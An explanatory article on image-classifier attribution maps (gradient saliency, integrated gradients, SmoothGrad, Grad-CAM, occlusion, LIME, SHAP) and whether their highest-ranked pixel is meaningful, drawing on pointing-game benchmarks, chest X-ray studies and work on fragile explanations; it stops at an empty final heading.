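# Whether an attribution map can identify a single most important pixel

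## How an attribution map ranks pixels

An attribution map, also called a saliency map or sensitivity map, is an array of numbers that shows how much each pixel of an image mattered to a neural network's output. Software usually displays the array as a heatmap over the image. The numbers also rank the pixels, so some pixel comes first whatever the image shows.

### The class score

An image classifier is a network that sorts images into a fixed list of classes, such as "gazelle" or "soup bowl". A colour image reaches it as a long list of numbers, three for every pixel: the brightness of red, of green and of blue. From that list the network computes a class score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$. Its answer for the image $x$ is the class with the highest score:

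$$\text{class}(x) = \arg\max_c S_c(x)$$

A final softmax step usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Many attribution methods use the score from before this step, because a class can gain probability simply when the scores of the other classes fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave this reason in a related experiment that generated images to suit a class.

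A class score is a single number for the whole image, and an attribution map shows which parts of the image produced it. Simonyan and colleagues set out to "rank the pixels" of an image by their influence on the score. They started with a simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $S(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b$. Here the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel, so the pixels can be ranked by the size of their weights. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, because the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others. Attribution methods are different ways of still assigning each pixel a single number.

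### Methods based on the gradient

The formulas below are shorter for a grey-scale image, in which each pixel $i$ has a single value $x_i$. In them, $S$ is the score of the class in question.

Gradient saliency, the method of Simonyan and colleagues, takes the size of the derivative:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A gradient-based attribution map scores a pixel by how fast the class score changes when that pixel changes very slightly. One backward pass through the network (backpropagation, also used in training) computes these derivatives for all pixels at once. Simonyan and colleagues made each of their early published maps by averaging the results from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image.

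Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$M_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value estimates how much of the score would disappear if the pixel went to zero. The estimate is exact for a weighted sum, because $w_ix_i$ is the pixel's share of the total. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, found that the multiplication improved saliency maps substantially. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, pointed out that if black has the value zero, a black pixel always scores zero, so the map for a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

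Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs a second image $x'$, the reference image, which is often plain black:

$$M_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients fades the reference image into the real one, averages each pixel's derivative along the way, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. The resulting pixel scores add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, the difference between the network's outputs for the real image and the reference. In practice a computer approximates the average using a finite number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of that difference. They designed the method to handle saturation, where the network's output has levelled off and the plain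 derivative is near zero. However, the pixel scores depend on the reference image.

These three methods can rank pixels differently even in a two-pixel image. Suppose the class score is $S = x_1^2 + 1.5\,x_2$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.8$. Gradient saliency gives the pixels scores of 2 and 1.5, and gradient times input gives them 2 and 1.2. For integrated gradients with a black reference image, the derivative for pixel 1 rises from 0 to 2 as the image fades in from black, averaging 1. The scores are therefore 1 and 1.2, which add up to the full class score of 2.2. Pixel 1 ranks first in the first two maps and pixel 2 ranks first in the third, although all three are calculated correctly.

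SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times and averages the maps of the noisy copies:

$$\hat M_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_i(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Its score for a pixel is therefore an average over near-identical images. Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Their formula averages signed derivatives. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives a version that averages absolute values. The difference matters for a ranking because a pixel whose derivative is +1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half scores 0 in the signed version and 1 in the absolute one.

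Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works at the network's last convolutional layer rather than at the pixels. That layer holds a stack of feature maps, small grids $A^k$ that each show where in the image one learned pattern occurs.

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average derivative of the class score over the map's $Z$ cells, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative totals to zero (the ReLU). In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells. When this grid is enlarged to fit an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell corresponds to a block of 256 pixels. The enlarged map may still have a single highest pixel, but its exact position within its neighbourhood is a result of the interpolation.

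Two other methods replace the derivative with their own rules for the backward pass. DeepLIFT, as described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes credit for the difference back to the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the pixels.

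### Methods that cover up parts of the image

The alternative to calculating a derivative is to remove something and see what happens. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply. The general formula for occlusion is

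$$M_p = S(x) - S(x \text{ with patch } p \text{ covered})$$

or, in words, the drop in the score when a patch disappears. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, notes that the form of the mask is arbitrary: a blur or a circle would do as well as a grey square. The method is also slow, since it runs the network hundreds of times for one image.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in 2016, covers many random combinations of pixels instead of one patch at a time. Let $z$ be a list of ones and zeros that records which pixels are visible, and $x_z$ the image with the others covered. LIME then looks for the simple function $g$ that minimises

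$$\sum_z \pi(z)\big(S(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

The method fits a weighted sum to the network's behaviour around one image and uses the weight $\phi_i$ as the score of pixel $i$. The factor $\pi(z)$ makes versions of the image close to the original count more, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated fits.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. With $v(T)$ for the score when only the pixels in the set $T$ are visible, and $d$ for the number of pixels,

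$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

This is the average change in the score when pixel $i$ is uncovered, taken over all possible orders of uncovering the pixels. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above about 20 features, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000. Practical versions therefore use a sample. The best known, KernelSHAP, draws random combinations of pixels and fits a weighted sum as LIME does, with a particular choice of $\pi$. Because the draws are random, two runs can give the same pixel different scores.

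In the two-pixel example, occlusion with black and an exact SHAP calculation both give 1 and 1.2, the same as integrated gradients. The three methods agree because neither pixel in the formula changes the effect of the other.

### From three colour channels to one number

Most of these methods score the red, green and blue values of a pixel separately, so ranking the pixels of a colour image requires a rule for combining three scores into one. The choice of rule can change the ranking even when the network, image and method stay the same. For example, if pixel A has channel gradients of (0.9, 0, 0) and pixel B has (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), A ranks higher when the rule takes the largest value (0.9 to 0.4), but B ranks higher when it takes the sum (1.2 to 0.9).

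Both rules are in use. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value across the channels. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the sum of the absolute values. *MambaLIFT* (2026) adds the channels first and takes the absolute value afterwards, so that channels with opposite signs cancel. *There and Back Again* (2020), which treats the same problem for the channels inside a network, includes the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) among the options. A third pixel C, with gradients of (0.8, −0.8, 0), separates the rules further:

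| Rule | A | B | C | Top pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | A |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 | C |
| Absolute value of the sum | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | B |
| Euclidean norm | 0.9 | 0.69 | 1.13 | C |

The rules give different results because they measure the effects of different changes to a pixel. The largest absolute value is the effect of moving one channel alone. The absolute value of the sum is the effect of moving all three together, which makes the pixel lighter or darker. The sum of absolute values is the effect of moving each channel in whichever direction raises the score. Readers can rarely tell from a finished heatmap which rule produced it, and researchers sometimes get it wrong too. In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues mistakenly described the rule of Simonyan and colleagues as the Euclidean norm.

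The sign raises a similar problem in grey-scale images. A pixel with a derivative of −0.9 may rank first by absolute value and last by signed value. Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and suggested that the sign depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one produce opposite signs. They also recommended capping scores at the 99th percentile before display, because a few very high values can leave the rest of the heatmap black. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 500 pixels then share the maximum, so the heatmap has no single top pixel, although the underlying array still does.

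### Comparing two rankings

The top pixel in an attribution map is the one with the highest score, and the top-k set is the k pixels with the highest scores. To find out whether a ranking survives some change, researchers compute two maps and compare them. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used two measures that have become common. One is the top-k intersection, which is the number of pixels that appear in both top-k sets, divided by k. If one map's top three pixels are a, b and c and the other's are b, c and f, the top-3 intersection is two thirds.

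The other measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of all the pixels. Without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Take five pixels that one map ranks a, b, c, d, e. If another map swaps the first two, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The table compares that map, and one that keeps a in first place but reverses all the rest, with the original.

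| Order in the second map | Same top pixel? | Top-2 intersection | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, c, d, e | No | 1 | 0.9 |
| a, e, d, c, b | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |

So the correlation, whether high or low, does not show whether the top pixel has kept its place. Each measure also has to be compared with the value expected from unrelated maps. Two unrelated top-1,000 sets in an image of 224 by 224 pixels would share about 2% of their members by chance. Rank correlation can be high simply because many pixels score exactly zero in both maps. *A Note about* (2018) illustrates this with random positive arrays of 784 numbers, the size of a small image of a handwritten digit. Once the same half of the positions is zero in both arrays, the correlation exceeds 0.8, although the remaining numbers are unrelated.

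### What first place leaves open

Every attribution map without ties has a top pixel, as does an array of random numbers, so ranking first is not by itself evidence that a pixel matters. The question is what else would have to be true for that rank to be informative.

Part of the answer is stability, which means how little a map or ranking changes when something that should not matter changes. Several things could unseat a top pixel:

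- a change to the image too faint for a person to notice;
- a second training run that produces an equally accurate model;
- a different attribution method;
- different settings of the same method, such as the noise level, the reference image or the rule for colour channels;
- the random draws in SmoothGrad, LIME or sampled SHAP.

A useful map must be faithful as well as stable, meaning that it reflects what the model actually uses. A method that always put the centre pixel first would be perfectly stable but provide no information about the network. Faithfulness is difficult to check. In an example from Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a network correctly labels a picture of ramen as "soup bowl". SmoothGrad highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM highlights the egg and the upper part of the bowl, and there is no known correct answer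 to show which map is right.

There are three positions on how to treat the highest-scoring pixel in an attribution map. The first is to rely on it, on the grounds that a well-chosen method measures a definite property of the network and the highest score marks where that property is strongest. The second is to distrust pixel rankings, because changes that should not matter can reorder them. The third is to use the map only as evidence about which region of the image mattered.

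## The case for relying on the highest-ranked pixel

In a gradient map, the top pixel has a definite meaning. Changing the value of pixel $i$ alone by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ changes the class score by about $\varepsilon M_i$, where $M_i$ is the pixel's score in the map. The top pixel is the one for which this change is largest.

It also wins a wider contest. Suppose someone can spread a tiny total change $\varepsilon$ over as many pixels as they like, moving pixel $i$ by $\delta_i$. The effect on the class score then has an upper limit:

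$$\Big|\sum_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i\Big| \;\le\; \max_i M_i \,\sum_i |\delta_i| \;=\; \varepsilon\,\max_i M_i$$

Putting the whole change into the top pixel reaches that limit. With derivatives of 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3 and a total change of 0.01, changing only the middle pixel moves the score by 0.008, while splitting the change evenly moves it by at most 0.0053. This meaning is exact but applies only to tiny changes.

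Other methods give their top pixel a different meaning. In integrated gradients, it accounts for the largest share of the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on the reference image. In occlusion, the top patch is the one that lowers the model's score most when covered. Someone who states which quantity they want to know can therefore rely on the top pixel even when two methods disagree.

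The top pixel of a gradient map is also reproducible. Gradient saliency involves no random draws, so two laboratories with the same network, image and colour rule get the same array apart from rounding. SmoothGrad and LIME also repeat exactly once the user fixes the random seed. Reproducibility in this sense only means that repeating the same calculation gives the same answer.

Finally, the top pixel is easy to check. Comparing a whole map with the outline of an object requires choosing a threshold above which pixels count as highlighted, and often how much to smooth the map. A single pixel needs no threshold, because the only check is whether it lies on the object.

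### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, turned this check into a standard test, the pointing game. It works as follows:

1. Take a photograph in which people have marked the objects, and choose a category that is present, such as "dog".
2. Compute the attribution map for that category's score. The researcher supplies the category, so the network's own classification errors do not affect the result.
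3. Find the top pixel.
4. Count a hit if it lies on any marked object of that category, or within 15 pixels of one. Otherwise count a miss.
5. For each category, divide the hits by the total number of attempts, then average these percentages over all categories.

The last step, averaging the hit rates across categories, keeps common categories from dominating the score. If a method hits 90 of 100 cats but 2 of 10 remote controls, its score is the mean of 90% and 20%, or 55%, although 84% of all its attempts were hits.

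Zhang and colleagues set the tolerance of 15 pixels so that they could fairly compare finer maps with those of the class activation map (CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM), a competing method whose grids were only 7 cells across on the shorter side. The code that Facebook published for the game draws a circle with a radius of 15 pixels around the top pixel and counts a hit if any part of the circle touches the object. The circle contains about 700 pixels, so the rules allow for uncertainty about the exact pixel.

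In a second concession, Zhang and colleagues blurred the maps from gradient saliency, layer-wise relevance propagation and deconvolution (an older backward-pass method) before looking for the maximum, because these maps were sparse and noisy. Blurring raised the methods' scores slightly. The highest point of a blurred map marks the centre of the neighbourhood with the highest weighted average, and the pixel there may have a low score in the original map.

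Zhang and colleagues played the game on two public sets of annotated photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007 (4,952 test images) and COCO (about 40,000 images and 80 categories), with three networks. The table gives the percentages for GoogleNet, where the methods generally did best. The "hard" columns cover cases where the category fills less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present.

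| Method | VOC, all | VOC, hard | COCO, all | COCO, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Gradient saliency | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Class activation map | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
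| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The first row shows that a high score can mean little. Pointing at the centre of every image, without any network, hits the object in 69.5% of cases on PASCAL VOC, because many of its photographs show one large object. Gradient saliency beats that by about 10 percentage points on GoogleNet and by 6.5 on VGG16. On the third network, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1%, which is lower than always choosing the centre.

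The hard cases are better evidence for relying on the highest-ranked pixel. On these, gradient saliency beats the centre baseline by 19 points on PASCAL VOC and 17 on COCO, so its highest-ranked pixel carries information about where the object is. It still misses the object in nearly two thirds of the hard COCO cases.

The last two rows show the methods Zhang and colleagues proposed. Excitation backprop starts a random walk at the class score and moves down through the network along positive connections. A location's score is the probability that the walk passes through it. The contrastive version subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which leaves the locations that distinguish elephants from everything else.

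The contrastive version of excitation backprop was the best at pointing to an object but poor at showing its extent. When Zhang and colleagues drew a box around the highlighted area of each map, 57.0% of the contrastive version's boxes were wrong, compared with 38.7% for the plain version and 41.6% for gradient saliency. A map's highest point can therefore be informative even when the rest of the map is a bad guide to the object, which is a reason to consider the point separately.

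However, that point need not come from a ranking of the image's own pixels. *There and Back Again* later repeats the game with maps taken at different depths of two networks. In its supplementary results, nearly every method did best with maps from a layer inside the network. The exception was guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency, which did best at the input pixels of VGG16. Layers inside a network usually have coarser grids than the image, so most of the best-performing "top pixels" were enlarged grid cells.

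Some misses are also hard to interpret. In one photograph the category was a sink, but the map's highest point fell on the faucet. Zhang and colleagues attribute the miss to sinks and faucets usually appearing together. If the network does recognise sinks by their faucets, the top pixel correctly marked what the network used, even though it counted as an error in the game.

### Pointing at disease in chest X-rays

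Medicine allows a more demanding version of the test, because specialists can be asked to point too. A 2022 study compared seven attribution methods on CheXlocalize, a collection of chest X-rays with outlines drawn by radiologists, for ten findings such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. The methods were Grad-CAM, its relatives Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. The study tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on three network architectures and the other four on one.

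Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others marked the single most representative point of each finding, and the team used the highest-valued pixel in each map as the equivalent point. A point counted as a hit if it fell inside the reference outline, and the hit rate is the share of points that were hits.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29% below that of the radiologists. Its hit rate was clearly lower for seven findings, and for the other three the difference was too small to be sure of. The largest gap, 66%, was for lung lesions, and the maps generally did worse on small or elongated findings. They could also miss findings that the network classified well. The network was excellent at detecting support devices such as pacemakers and tubes, but the top pixel landed on them only 35.5% of the time.

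The team also measured how much the highlighted area overlapped with the outlines. Grad-CAM scored 24% below the radiologists on overlap but beat them on two findings. Its single points beat them on none, so reducing the map to one pixel made it look worse compared with the radiologists.

The radiologists' results give some support to using single points. Their outlines often differed, and even for enlarged hearts, where agreement was highest, the overlap with the reference was only 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their points fell inside the reference outline more than 90% of the time for four of the findings. This is an easier test, since a point can land anywhere inside the outline, but a doctor who wants to know where to look may need only such a point.

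In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the same X-rays with a newer network, EfficientNetV2-S. They compared it with their own design, which cuts the X-ray into 64 square patches, classifies each patch separately and averages the results. Each patch's score is its exact contribution to the average, so no attribution method has to estimate it. They tried two versions of the map, one with the raw patch scores and one with the scores multiplied by the predicted probability of the finding. The table gives the hit rates in percent, with the radiologists' figures from the 2022 study.

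| Finding | Radiologists | Grad-CAM | MedicalPatchNet, raw | MedicalPatchNet, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 55.9 | 42.4 | 39.5 | 49.3 |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 87.0 | 40.6 | 38.9 | 49.0 |
| Enlarged heart | 97.2 | 37.6 | 26.9 | 46.4 |
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) | 51.0 | 51.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Edema | 76.9 | 65.0 | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| Enlarged central chest | 95.7 | 39.2 | 32.0 | 41.9 |
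| Lung lesion | 85.0 | 21.6 | 56.4 | 28.1 |
| Fluid around the lung | 71.8 | 30.8 | 37.2 | 46.6 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 100.0 | 19.5 | 79.4 | 49.8 |
| Support devices | 93.3 | 27.2 | 66.8 | 40.9 |
| Mean | 81.4 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 47.1 |

The figures for lung lesions and pneumothorax are based on few X-rays. For pneumothorax, the 95% confidence interval is 0 to 50% for Grad-CAM and 50 to 100% for the raw patch map. The pattern is firmer elsewhere, with the top pixel falling in the right place in fewer than half of the cases on average, compared with four out of five for a specialist's point.

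The last two columns are odd because multiplying every patch within a single map by the same probability cannot change their order, so the top patch should stay where it is. But Wienholt and colleagues can also smooth their maps by shifting the X-ray slightly many times and averaging the results. The scaling then gives more weight to the copies for which the network produced a higher probability. This is presumably why the hit rate rises by almost 20 points for enlarged hearts and falls by 26 for support devices.

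With enlarged hearts, too, a sensible top pixel can count as a miss. Wienholt and colleagues note that radiologists point to the whole silhouette of the heart, while the maps tend to highlight the parts of its edge that best distinguish a large heart from a normal one. If the highest-ranked pixel falls just outside that edge, it counts as a miss, although it may mark exactly what the network used.

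They make the same objection with an imaginary set of X-rays in which every image of a fracture contains a small letter "R" and every image of an intact bone contains an "L". A network could classify these images perfectly by reading the letter. An attribution method that correctly highlighted the letter would never score a hit, while one that highlighted random pieces of bone would sometimes score one by landing on a fracture. Real networks have taken similar shortcuts, and Wienholt and colleagues cite one that detected pneumonia partly from such letters. A hit shows that the top pixel agrees with a human label, but it shows what the network used only if the network learned to rely on the same regions people do. A miss may be the fault of either the network or the attribution method.

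A top pixel in the wrong place can be more useful than one in the right place. In one X-ray that the network had wrongly labelled as pneumothorax, MedicalPatchNet and three ordinary attribution methods all highlighted a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. A radiologist who sees this has good reason to discount the prediction.

The choice of method also matters, and the best method for one task may be the worst for another. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* uses the pointing game on foreign objects in chest X-rays, and Grad-CAM scored lowest of all the methods tested.

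### When two hits are not equally good

A hit depends on one pixel and ignores the rest of the map. Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), in *The Weighting Game*, proposed to measure instead how much of the map's total lies on the object:

$$W = \frac{\sum_{i \in D} M_i}{\sum_i M_i}$$

Here $D$ is the outline of the object, widened by a few pixels. The main example compares a map for "zebra" with a map for "person". Both score 100% in the pointing game because each map's top pixel lies on the right object, but the zebra map has 61.6% of its weight on the zebra, while the person map has only 14.7% on the person. Maps for "horse" and "boat" score zero because the top pixel narrowly misses the object, although 64.6% and 52.6% of their weight is in the right place.

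Someone who relies on the top pixel can reply that nothing in the first pair counts against it, since it was on the object both times. The trouble is how easily a thinly spread map could have given the opposite result. Consider two maps of six pixels, of which the first two belong to the object:

| Map | Object | Background | Result | Weight on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | Hit | 80% |
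| B | 0.21, 0.00 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.19 | Hit | 21% |

In map B, moving 0.02 from one background pixel to another that scores 0.20 turns the hit into a miss, although the object's share of the weight stays at 21%. The same shift in map A changes neither the hit nor the object's share. The pointing game counts both maps equally as hits, and only the size of the top pixel's lead shows that map B was close to a tie.

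Which method is better can also depend on the measure. Raatikainen and Rahtu found that on the network ResNet50, Ablation-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, scored higher than guided backpropagation at pointing (29.3% to 25.9%) but placed less of its weight on the object (21.1% to 24.5%). Grad-CAM on ResNet50 scored higher at pointing than Layer-CAM on a vision transformer (38.0% to 34.2%), but the two placed nearly equal shares of their weight on the object (30.5% and 30.6%).

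### Training a network to get the order right

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger et al., 2026) extends the view that order matters by training a second network, the explainer, to produce maps whose order does well on both the deletion and insertion tests. These tests remove or restore pixels from the highest-ranked down and track the class probability, so their results depend only on the order of the scores.

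Sorting is an obstacle to this kind of training. A small change in the scores either leaves the order as it was or flips it abruptly, so there is no slope for the training to follow. Schinagl and colleagues replace it with a soft version. For $N$ items with scores $a_i$, they set up evenly spaced target values $p_j$ from 1 down to $1/N$, one for each rank, and compute how well each item fits each rank:

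$$L_{ij} = -(a_i - p_j)^2$$

The computer adds some random noise, divides by a "temperature" $\tau$, takes exponentials and rescales the rows and columns of the table until each adds up to one. Each entry then gives the degree to which item $i$ holds rank $j$. If two items score 0.9 and 0.6, with a temperature of 0.1 and no noise, the higher one holds first place to a degree of 0.82. If they score 0.76 and 0.74, the degree is only 0.52, so the two items share first place almost equally.

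Schinagl and colleagues rank regions of the image during training. They lay a grid over the image, average the attribution map within each square and sort the averages. The grid size varies at random from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28, so the squares in a 224 by 224 pixel image are 8 to 32 pixels wide. Ranking regions saves computation, and they also feared that an explainer trained on single pixels would learn to exploit the network's weaknesses, much as attackers can sometimes alter a prediction by changing one pixel. For the same reason, they penalise isolated peaks in the map. The finished explainer scores every pixel, but training compared only averages over at least 64 pixels.

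On 50,000 ImageNet photographs and a vision transformer, the method's average class probability during deletion was 0.138, compared with 0.186 for integrated gradients and 0.286 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). A slower method did slightly worse on deletion (0.142) but better on insertion. After three extra training steps on each test image, the explainer had the best scores on both tests. However, each new network needs its own explainer, and Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that the two tests are imperfect measures of an explanation's quality and depend on the choice of reference image.

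This success supports the ranking as a whole much more than it supports the choice of the top pixel. The deletion score averages the model's probability over $N$ images, the first with the top pixel removed, the second with the top two removed, and so on. Swapping the first and second pixels changes only the first of these images. Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, the swap can change the score by at most $1/N$, or about 0.00002 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Training tests the ranking even more coarsely, with only 16 steps per image. On a 28 by 28 grid, each step removes about 49 more regions, so the explainer gets almost no feedback on which of them should come first.

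## The case that pixel rankings are too fragile to rely on

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warned that a saliency map can mislead because it explains the network's behaviour only at one image: "Once you move a single pixel, you may get a very different saliency map." A weighted sum does not have this problem, since its weights are the same for every image. Lipton gave no experiment and did not say how often a map changes this much.

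A two-pixel example shows how a small change to an image can change which pixel ranks first. Suppose the class score is the product of the two pixel values, $S = x_1x_2$, so the derivative for each pixel is the value of the other. With $x_1 = 0.50$ and $x_2 = 0.51$, gradient saliency gives pixel 1 a score of 0.51 and pixel 2 a score of 0.50, so pixel 1 ranks first. Brightening pixel 1 by 0.02, about five steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, leaves its own score at 0.51 but raises the score of pixel 2 to 0.52. Pixel 2 now ranks first, although its value has not changed and the class score has risen only from 0.255 to 0.265.

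The experiment closest to Lipton's remark is in *Sparse Attacks for Manipulating Explanations in Deep Neural Network Models*, by Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2023). They tried to alter a map by changing as few input features as possible while keeping the prediction the same. They could hide the k most important features of the original map by changing fewer than k features. This result does not extend to Lipton's single pixel, because for k = 1 it would mean changing no features.

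### Changing the map but not the label

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that change every pixel slightly. Ghorbani and colleagues set the pattern in 2017, in a paper that appeared at a conference in 2019. For an image $x$ with attribution map $I(x)$, they looked for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_\delta \; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i, \quad \text{class}(x+\delta) = \text{class}(x)$$

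Here $D$ measures how much the two maps differ. The first condition limits the change in each image value to at most $\varepsilon$, which keeps the change hard to see. A limit of 8 on the scale of 0 to 255 is about 3% of the range. The second condition requires the predicted label to stay the same, because a different prediction would naturally have a different explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues also divided each map's scores by their sum, so that doubling every score would not count as a change.

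They were concerned partly because a doctor might choose a biopsy site from the highlighted part of a scan. It would be disturbing if a scan that looked the same and received the same diagnosis had a different area highlighted.

The search takes 300 steps. At each step, the computer works out whether raising or lowering each value in the image would make the maps differ more. It moves the value by 0.5 in that direction and trims any change that exceeds the limit. Among the images produced that still get the original label, it keeps the one whose map differs most from the original map. The search needs second derivatives, which are zero in a network built from ReLUs. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore searched on a copy of the network with smooth curves in place of the ReLUs, and the resulting images also changed the original network's maps.

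They tried three versions of the search, each with its own $D$:

- The top-k version lowers the total score of the pixels in the original top-k set.
- The mass-center version moves the map's centre of mass (the average pixel position, weighted by score) as far as it can.
- The targeted version raises the total score inside a region chosen beforehand.

As a control, they also added or subtracted the full $\varepsilon$ at random for each value, with no search.

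None of these versions targets only the top pixel. Three pixels in a row with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have their centre of mass at position 1.7. If the scores change to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the centre moves to 1.9, but the first pixel still has the highest score.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested gradient saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, mainly on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small pre-trained network, classified correctly. At a limit of 8, random noise alone left less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000 on average, for all three methods. The top-k and mass-center searches disrupted the rankings far more, while the label stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed. The two searches were about equally effective by top-1,000 intersection and rank correlation, but the mass-center search made the maps look more different to a viewer. Integrated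 gradients was the most robust of the three methods. In one targeted example, the network still labelled a photograph "trailer truck", but the focus of all three maps shifted to a cloud above the truck.

CIFAR-10 photographs, which are only 32 by 32 pixels, were less fragile. Ghorbani and colleagues had expected this from their analysis of how sharply the gradient turns between neighbouring images, which predicts more fragility in networks with more inputs. But the comparison is not clean, because the CIFAR-10 network had a different design and an accuracy of 73%, and the top-k set was 100 of 1,024 pixels, so even unrelated maps would share about 10% of it.

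Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) soon found the same kind of instability in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. They made a barely visible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff, which moved the class probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map. They also found that methods that query the model on altered inputs, such as LIME, were generally less stable than gradient-based ones.

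### What an overlap of 30% means for the top pixel

The random control is in some ways more worrying than the searches, because every photograph contains some noise, while an attacker needs access to the network and a reason to interfere.

An overlap of 30% is fifteen times the 2% expected by chance, so the ranking still carries much information about the image. But about 700 of the original 1,000 pixels have dropped out. Their replacements may lie right next to them, so some researchers consider top-k intersection too strict. Ghorbani and colleagues themselves observed that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, although small pockets within them were sensitive.

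The overlap does not directly measure whether the top pixel keeps its place. If a map has scores of 0.90, 0.42, 0.41, 0.40 and 0.39, and each can change by up to 0.03, the second and third pixels may both drop out of the top-3 set, but no pixel can overtake the first. In a map with scores of 0.41, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10, changes of the same size can swap the first two pixels while the top-2 set stays the same. An average overlap of 30% is therefore possible whether the top pixel almost always keeps its place or almost never does. Low overlap is a reason to distrust the top pixel only if the highest scores are also close together.

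### Ordinary changes to a photograph

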